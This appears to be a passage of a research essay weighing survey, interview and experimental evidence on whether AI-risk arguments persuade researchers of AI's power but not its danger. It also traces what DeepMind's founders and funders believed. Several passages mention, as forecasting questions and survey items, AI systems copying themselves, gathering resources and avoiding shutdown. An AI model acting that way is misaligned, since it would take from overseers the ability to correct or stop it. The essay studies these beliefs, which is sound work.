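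If the second kind of change were common, people who rejected the danger claim should also have reported lasting effects, and they did. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 of the other 35 (60%). Shermohammed and Gates suggested that unconvinced researchers had simply found the discussion interesting, which would fit Bostrom's attention hazard. But a gap that size could easily arise by chance, and the difference was reversed for the shutdown argument, with 25 of the 46 who accepted it (54%) reporting a lasting effect, compared with 17 of the other 36 (47%).

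The new actions are just as hard to interpret. None of the people who expressed interest in alignment research during the interview later reported a new action, and almost everyone who did report one had never heard of AI alignment before. Some of the 12 may have started working on more powerful AI, but most of Gates's interviewees were already improving AI systems of some kind, so the interviews are a poor test of whether warnings lead people to join the field.

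Gates's data are better evidence on whether people who accept the danger claim act on it. Gates asked some of the researchers if they would work on alignment. Among the 50 who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument about designers' intentions said no, as did 69% of those who hadn't accepted it. The comparison overstates the doubters' willingness, because Gates usually didn't ask people who had rejected the arguments. Most of the convinced researchers had other priorities, lacked the right skills or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems.

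One of these researchers may have accepted the claims about both AI's power and its danger but seen no reason to change jobs. An advocate who found the researcher still improving image classifiers a year later might conclude that only the claim about power had been persuasive. None of the four routes from the warning to capabilities work describes this researcher, who was already doing that work before hearing the argument and continued afterwards.

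### Which readings researchers liked

In a small pilot study the same year, Gates and Collin Burns had 28 authors of machine learning papers go through the same eight essays and talks about AI safety in a set order. The participants rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The results seem at first to fit the worry. The researchers most liked Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series of essays that begins by arguing that machine learning systems have changed qualitatively as they grew and will do so again. This is close to the capability claim, and the essays spend little time on catastrophe. The researchers least liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, which makes the danger claim at length.

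But the two items differ in other ways. Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher who writes for other researchers and draws on experimental results, while Carlsmith reasons step by step about systems that don't exist yet. In their comments, participants said they wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers, and that they disliked philosophical approaches. Some also complained about the subject itself, saying they disliked the emphasis on fear and existential risk.

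Stuart Russell, Sam Bowman and John Schulman, whose pieces ranked in the middle, all wrote as machine learning researchers who took alignment seriously. Participants agreed with them more than with Carlsmith or Ajeya Cotra, who isn't a machine learning researcher, so researchers seem more receptive to warnings from colleagues. But Gates isn't an AI researcher either, and Gates's talk, which was entirely about alignment and its risks, ranked near the top. Participants may have favored the talk because Gates was running the study and paying them, though their comments on it were no gentler than their comments on the other items.

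Gates and Burns didn't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who presented it. That would have required putting Steinhardt's name on Carlsmith's talk, or asking a machine learning researcher to make Carlsmith's case with experiments. Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether any of the items had changed anyone's mind. A person can enjoy an essay because it tells them what they already think, and can dislike a talk that leaves them worried.

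Even so, the ranking could help produce the outcome that safety advocates fear. After the results came out, one commenter planned to rely on Steinhardt's essays and Gates's talk, which together cover both claims. But advocates who sent only the favourite would be giving researchers a good argument for AI's growing power and none for its danger, so readers would be convinced only of its power. A gentle introduction could plausibly make people more receptive to the other arguments later, but the pilot didn't follow up with participants.

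### A randomized test

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) measured how far AI experts agreed with nine statements before and after reading a short passage. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. He based the statements on the most common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews.

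A computer assigned each person one of four passages at random:

- an extract from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarizes the alignment problem;
- an extract from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, which is mostly about ones other than AI;
- an extract from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future with very powerful AI;
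- a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the control.

Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. After reading, people were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about them. But Field couldn't distinguish these changes from chance, and people who read Aschenbrenner responded much like people who read *WIRED*. Field took this as a sign that people's worldviews are hard to change and suggested that people may be defensive.

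A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations. Persuasive messages rarely have effects that large, and a few minutes' reading on a subject that experts have heard about for years should have a smaller effect than most. The result rules out dramatic changes of mind in either direction, including researchers suddenly coming to believe that AGI is near after reading about AI risk. But it is weak evidence about the small, uneven changes that would be enough for selective persuasion.

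The answers that people gave *before* reading are more informative, and they don't fit the hypothesis well.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
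| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |

Most researchers rejected the first statement and agreed with the third, the opposite of what we would expect if they typically believed in AI's power but not its danger. However, 27% is a low estimate of how many accepted the capability claim. Field used a demanding definition of AGI, as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Someone could also doubt that existing methods would get there but expect new ones to do so soon.

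The 77% is a high estimate of how many accepted the danger claim. It is easy to agree that researchers "should be concerned", and a respondent could have been thinking of terrorists or unscrupulous companies. Since 43% also called the risks overstated, at least 20% of the sample agreed with both statements. People can think that a risk deserves attention and that its loudest advocates exaggerate it.

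Some participants' comments confirm that they didn't take AI's power for granted. When asked what was wrong with the passage they had read, two criticized extrapolating trends into the future, and one of them compared it to Kurzweil's predictions. Another complained that the United States was restricting AI while its enemies overtook it. That complaint uses the competition frame, but the survey can't show whether the participant got it from the passage.

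One group held views closer to the ones that worry safety advocates. Participants who thought of AI as a controllable tool also tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on whether people can always turn AI off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted anyone to build it. Wanting AGI may have made them less willing to see a danger, or seeing little danger may have made them want AGI.

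Of the three main groups, people in industry were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the least inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI or that safety work wastes time. These answers fit neither story, but the averages fit a group of only 14, so a few different replies would change the results. The safety researchers, apparently seven of them, had the most confidence in existing methods and were the most worried, so belief in AI's power and belief in its danger went together, as they did in Gates's interviews.

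Field concluded that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of participants knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people. Of the participants familiar with it, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

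This weakly supports the idea that researchers reject the danger claim because they haven't understood it. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with disagreeing that the risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who find the arguments alarming are also more likely to read about them and learn the vocabulary, and the safety researchers in the sample had done so as part of their jobs. The passages Field used to explain the danger had no clear effect on scepticism.

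### Audiences outside the field

Views changed more after a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

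The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose by six percentage points. Estimates tended to rise more among people who had heard less about the arguments beforehand.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
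| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The bottom row gives little support to the idea that experts resist the danger claim. "Expert level" was how people described their own familiarity with arguments about AI risk, and they may not have been AI researchers. Only two of the ten changed their answers, and Kestin and Soares accepted that this was weak evidence of a downward trend. People who already know an argument also have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again, because they have already taken it into account. If anything in the hour was new to them, it may have been a counterargument, such as Kestin's suggestion that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

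The newcomers' answers show that people can quickly become more convinced of the danger, but these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Some may also have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk.

They also didn't ask about AI's power. They asked about the overall chance of a catastrophe, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to interfere. Someone could therefore have raised their estimate just because they now thought powerful AI was more likely, like the computer scientist whose P(D) tripled while P(D given C) stayed the same.

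Four informal polls of the American public, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, avoided that problem. About 570 people took part in total. They estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment *if* humanity developed it. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The mean estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%.

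A short argument therefore barely changed P(D given C). The difference from the Harvard result may be due to the audience, the length of the event or the question, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to a change in people's views of AI's power. A study that asked the same people both questions could show how much of a rise in worry comes from each claim.

Small details of the polls changed the results considerably. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people moved their answers down while 7 moved them up. Without the counterarguments, more people moved up than down. People also changed their answers more when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place.

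AI Impacts told some people that they were about to read an argument that AI might threaten humanity, then gave them a dummy argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the top for how compelling people found it, but third from the bottom for how much it raised their estimates of catastrophe. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of catastrophe from 26% to zero. The participants were paid or casual survey-takers rather than engineers, but their responses are a reason not to read much into Gates and Burns's ratings, or into a listener's comment that the part about power was very convincing.

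The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or changes that come too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent with bad goals were less effective, and an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. If researchers respond the same way, they may accept that AI is dangerous while thinking mainly of what other people will do with it. This view of the danger is the easiest to reconcile with a plan to build AI first.

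Two other experiments on the public each tested only one half of the argument. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen Americans that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people told it was imminent weren't significantly more alarmed about jobs than people told it was distant. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the other half by showing people stories about existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the stories made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about AI's present harms.

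Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures AI researchers' views on both AI's power and its danger, before and after they read an argument, and compares them with researchers who read something else. Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Field's. It would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a short text. Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, 87 reached the final part, so at that rate an experimenter would have to email nearly 10,000 researchers. Surveys of AI researchers' opinions have already collected answers from thousands of people, so adding a randomly assigned passage to one of them would be a cheap way to run the experiment.

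## How expert beliefs about power and danger have moved

If AI risk arguments were persuading many researchers of AI's power but not its danger, surveys should show them expecting powerful AI sooner while their estimates of the danger stay the same. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about both since 2016, and its results seem at first to fit this prediction. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, while their median estimate of the chance of disaster stayed at 5%.

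### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares three rounds of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and 738 of them replied in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It ran another round in 2024, but as of spring 2026 the 2023 results were the newest it had published.

The survey defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds nearly the same.

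| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that AI can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that AI can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who want society to give safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

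The question about outcomes told people to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, so it measured how likely they thought disaster was if such AI is built. Someone who learns only that AI is improving faster than they thought has no obvious reason to change that estimate. A steady 5% with a date 13 years earlier still means that people expect the same danger sooner. A question about disaster before a deadline would be a better test, because the answer should rise as powerful AI comes to seem nearer. AI Impacts asked some people about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, but only in 2023.

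Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' views of AI's danger changed more than their views of its power, which is nearly the reverse of selective persuasion. Their forecasts for when human-level AI would arrive hardly changed, but they became less hopeful about the likely outcome and much more supportive of safety research. Stuart Russell has warned that advanced AI will give people what they ask for instead of what they want, and researchers came to see this version of the alignment problem as more important and more difficult. By 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Researchers still didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems. Gates heard much the same from researchers who accepted the danger arguments but had other priorities.

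Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' mean estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, probably because people like round numbers, so many can change their answers without changing the middle one. Researchers also gave slightly less probability to extremely good outcomes, so their estimates shifted towards less extreme outcomes overall. This counts against reading the fall as researchers dismissing the danger just as they became convinced of AI's power, because researchers who wanted to feel better about building AI should have shifted probability from the very bad outcomes to the very good ones.

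### What else happened between the surveys

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after one AI Impacts survey and almost a year before the next. Researchers who moved their forecasts earlier had just watched AI improve, which is enough to explain the change without any argument about risk. In the same period, safety advocates published two widely signed letters and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers therefore saw more evidence of AI's power while also hearing more warnings about it, and there was no comparison group that had missed either. AI Impacts also surveyed a new sample each time, so we can't tell from the averages whether any individual changed their mind.

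Warnings about AI may have lowered estimates of danger by prompting people to act. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a debate in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in which six worried experts reduced their estimates of catastrophe in spring 2023. Three of them attributed the change to policymakers and the public starting to respond. If researchers reason like this, a successful warning will lower the estimates of danger in a survey, which will make it look as if the warning failed to persuade them.

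The jump in dates is also less reliable than it looks. In 2023, the forecasts for when AI could do every task and when it could do every occupation were 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. People who gave the chance of human-level AI by fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, compared with 17 years for people who gave a year for each fixed probability. AI Impacts used nearly identical questions in each round, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than any of the dates. For 32 narrower tasks, such as building a payment website or folding laundry, researchers' forecasts became only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks they became later.

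### Criticisms of the surveys

AI Impacts is interested in existential risk, and some critics think this shaped its survey results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They think that asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Other critics suspect that worried people were more likely to take part, or that people write 5% when they mean something much smaller.

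Grace answered many of these complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. About 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people could have quit over the questions about extinction. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Only about one in ten respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%.

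That last result is good evidence that campaigners didn't inflate the median. But it also counts against the view that arguments about AI risk produced it, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as the whole sample. Five per cent may be what a cautious person writes for any disaster they can't rule out. In another study, respondents gave chances of extinction nearly a million times lower when prompted differently. AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would write 0 or 1, not 5.

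Most of these problems would affect every round in much the same way, so they cast more doubt on the 5% figure than on its stability. But that stability may be partly luck. According to Grace and colleagues, a different team surveyed authors from two of the same conferences in 2019 and got a median of 2%.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking them for probabilities. They collected the answers in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. Of the 4,260 people who gave usable responses, 3,718 wrote an answer to this question.

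The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, and smaller groups mentioned advanced AI, safety in general or human disempowerment. These last five categories add up to at most 12%.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and not as a potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey's question about danger measured priorities, so the results don't show that half of researchers accept AI's power and very few accept its danger. Someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, so the results are compatible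 with those from AI Impacts. The statement about AGI also gave no definition or date, so agreeing with it is a weak form of the claim that AI will become powerful. Field's respondents were much more doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI.

The researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, at 5% compared with 1% of those who didn't. They were also much more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Perhaps different people within the group held these two views. But believing in AI's power could also make the same person find both the danger more credible and the work more attractive.

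Researchers worry mostly about what other people will do with AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. AI Impacts found a similar pattern when it asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. About 73% of its respondents had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share had that level of concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. Asked about 11 traits that AI systems might have by 2043, the median researcher rated only one, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not. A researcher could hold all these views and still want to build AI first.

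Researchers were much more positive about AI overall than the British public but had similar worries. Some 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28%. Both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public survey took place a year earlier.

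More than three-quarters of the researchers worked at universities or research organizations, so they weren't typical of the people building the most powerful systems. Those at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which is consistent with a motive to reject the danger. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry, which people flattered by their own power would be unlikely to do.

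AI Impacts considers the London survey weaker than its own and puts the London response rate at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. Their usable responses come to about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

Another survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, suggests that researchers can be optimistic about AI without ignoring its dangers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao's team grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, at 41%, thought both were high, and only 21% were simply positive. Among the public, 21% thought both were high and 4% were positive.

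### Two months of argument

Surveys take about fifteen minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether much longer discussion would bring opposing sides closer together. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks discussing AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

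The institute asked the sceptics to prepare by reading Karnofsky's series on the most important century. Participants then argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, in which each had to summarize the other's views. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

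| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

All figures are medians. "Catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse so complete that, for example, the human population would stay below a million for the next million years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

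The sceptics seem to have accepted AI's power but not its danger. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of powerful AI gives a rough probability of catastrophe given powerful AI, P(D given C), of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, so nearly all of their disagreement was about the danger. Financial motive doesn't explain this disagreement very well, since most of the sceptics didn't earn their living from AI. Nor does difficulty understanding the arguments, since both groups could summarize each other's well.

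The bottom row of the table suggests that the sceptics accepted less of the capability claim than the 90% implies. They expected AI to be better than people at most economically useful thinking, but they didn't expect it to become the main force in the world for another four centuries. Some thought that physical abilities would matter too, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The sceptics would count as convinced of AI's power in a survey if they were asked only whether AI will be very capable, but the case for danger depends on a stronger kind of power, which they doubt.

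Participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5. Progress in many other AI capabilities would narrow it even less. The two sides mostly expected the same developments over the next few years but disagreed about what those developments would lead to.

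Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between sceptics and the concerned group to more general views. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, although they said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make them more concerned. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The sceptics' preference for demonstrations over theoretical arguments is not necessarily a bias.

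Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, are more inclined to blame bias. They report on a larger tournament in 2022, in which neither side changed the other's views much in four months, despite rewards for sharing persuasive arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when events won't prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how worried other people were. If so, bias affects the worried at least as much as the sceptics. But extreme long-range forecasts could also be honest, since anyone who expects an AI catastrophe in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for next year.

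Both sides in the 2023 debate also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would become more or less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people assume that a trusted colleague who changes their mind has learned something. If so, public statements by respected researchers may spread belief in the danger more than further argument would.

### Researchers who publicly accept the danger

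In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One participant in the institute's debate, who lowered their estimate of catastrophe from 60% to 30%, cited "a public statement by most of the leading figures", apparently this one.

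In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines; and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The signatories warn that automating AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This would endanger the people building AI as well as everyone else, so the signatories can't have been thinking only of terrorists or rival countries. They also write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is how people reason when they accept that AI is both powerful and dangerous but build it anyway.

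The letter's signers requested support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. That is less than some of the coverage suggested. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the American government to slow the pace of AI development. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could sign the letter as a precaution, and Schulman mentioned only a "possible need" for coordination. A slowdown that applied to everyone also wouldn't put the signers' own companies behind, which, by the logic of solution aversion, should make the danger easier for them to admit.

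People who sign letters aren't a random sample, so over a thousand signatures can't show what the rest of the staff believe. A signature in 2026 also doesn't show what someone believed when they took the job. A researcher could have joined in 2018 because they were excited about AI's power and accepted the danger years later, which would fit Karnofsky's story. The letter does rule out the idea that the people at the top of the field have generally failed to take in the danger.

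### Power without an argument

By 2026 the capability claim needed much less arguing than when Karnofsky wrote about it. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would take. In April 2026 the best system could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. That month the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of experts, whose median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

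An engineer who joins an AI company now may have seen every working day what AI can do, yet never heard an argument about its risks. Safety advocates are hardly responsible for that engineer's belief in AI's power. They can also start with the danger when they talk to the engineer, whereas Karnofsky's speaker had to argue for AI's power first.

Even so, experts' expectations of AI's importance have moved slowly. The panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Because this comparison follows the same people, it is better evidence of changed minds than the AI Impacts surveys, but it covers AI's importance, not its danger.

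In the panel's next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. This is partly because extremely powerful AI is more likely to exist in the rapid scenario. But optimists and pessimists on the panel also agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, so they see AI's power as a reason to expect danger. If they follow their own reasoning, their overall estimates of catastrophe should rise as evidence of rapid progress accumulates. The institute could check this by surveying the same people again. Experts who had been persuaded of AI's power but not its danger would raise their forecasts of its power but not their estimates of catastrophe.

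## What the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic believed and did

The founders and first funders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are a better test of whether warnings lead people to build AI than the researchers in surveys and interviews, because most of those researchers were already building it. Several of the founders and funders heard the arguments about AI risk before they had a company to protect, and some wrote down what they thought at the time. Most said that AI could be disastrous for humanity, and then built it or paid for it. That looks more like believing "we should build it first" than like being persuaded of AI's power but not its danger. It is harder to tell which danger they had in mind and whether they were as afraid as they said.

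### Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had the closest ties to the AI risk movement. His doctoral work on superintelligent machines had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's charity. He told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university. Kurzweil is an optimist, so if Legg's memory is right, he came to believe in AI's power through an optimistic book rather than a warning.

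Legg also took the danger seriously before he had a company. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk in London to about 50 people, and his last slide described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, thought the scenario deserved a lot of attention. In 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction soon after AI reached human level might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought too few people were aware of the risk, but he worried that if awareness grew, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. He was already running an AI company when he expressed this worry, twelve years before Karnofsky published a similar one.

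*Funding safe AGI* quotes a 2009 blog post in which Legg gave his reasons for building AGI anyway. To him, the Singularity Institute seemed to believe that AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct system, could produce anything safe. Legg thought that "betting on one horse" would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organization that would back several promising teams, drop the ones that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would switch to making its design as safe as possible. In 2011 he added that abstract analysis of a human-level AI's safety would be very shaky, because people didn't yet agree on what intelligence was or how such an AI would work.

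Many scientists would sympathize with that last point, but one reader objected that people can study a type of system and check that it is safe without trying to build one. Legg's plan also needs a team to change its priorities just when it is closest to winning. In 2023, shortly before DeepMind released its Gemini model, Legg said the company was doing nothing special to make Gemini behave, but might need more interesting techniques in another generation or two. He put the chance of solving the alignment problem by 2028 at 70%.

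Legg used to tell people who applied to work at DeepMind how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose. He watched how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said these conversations made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job. DeepMind's staff don't include anyone who found the warning so convincing that they stayed away, so their example can't show how often such conversations put people off.

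Hassabis didn't need a risk argument to convince him of AI's power either. His biographer Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens, when AI could do almost nothing. But he met Legg at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of another interview with Mallaby.

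Hassabis's plan for avoiding disaster was nearly the opposite of Legg's. He hoped to gather the best researchers into a single project, perhaps in a secluded research centre, to build superintelligence safely. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's biography, quotes passages that compare this idea with the Manhattan Project. A single project would have no rivals to race against, so its members could slow down whenever they needed to. But everyone else with talent and money would have to accept that the project should be DeepMind. According to the podcast Unsupervised Learning, Hassabis no longer believes that one lab can solve the problem and now thinks that only governments can.

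### The people who paid for DeepMind

DT Next reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel in 2010, which was his clearest contribution to the company. They met at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, when Hassabis was in San Francisco looking for investors. Mallaby writes that Hassabis caught Thiel's interest with a remark about the balance between bishops and knights in chess, was invited to Thiel's house and made his pitch there. Thiel invested about $2 million. Mallaby doubts that anyone else would have backed an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

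The AI risk movement helped start a company that builds powerful AI, but this didn't require anyone to misunderstand an argument. Hassabis already wanted to build AI, and the conference let him meet Thiel, a rich man who was open to strange ideas. The *Book review* says that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. A funder who mainly worried about who would control AI would have had more reason to keep investing as others took an interest.

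Jaan Tallinn, who had accepted both claims by 2011, was that kind of funder. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, an interviewer described his early fear as Yudkowsky's scenario of AI getting out of control very quickly. He invested in DeepMind, and later in Anthropic, to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. The idea was that these companies would find investors anyway, and an investor who feared AI would push them towards safety.

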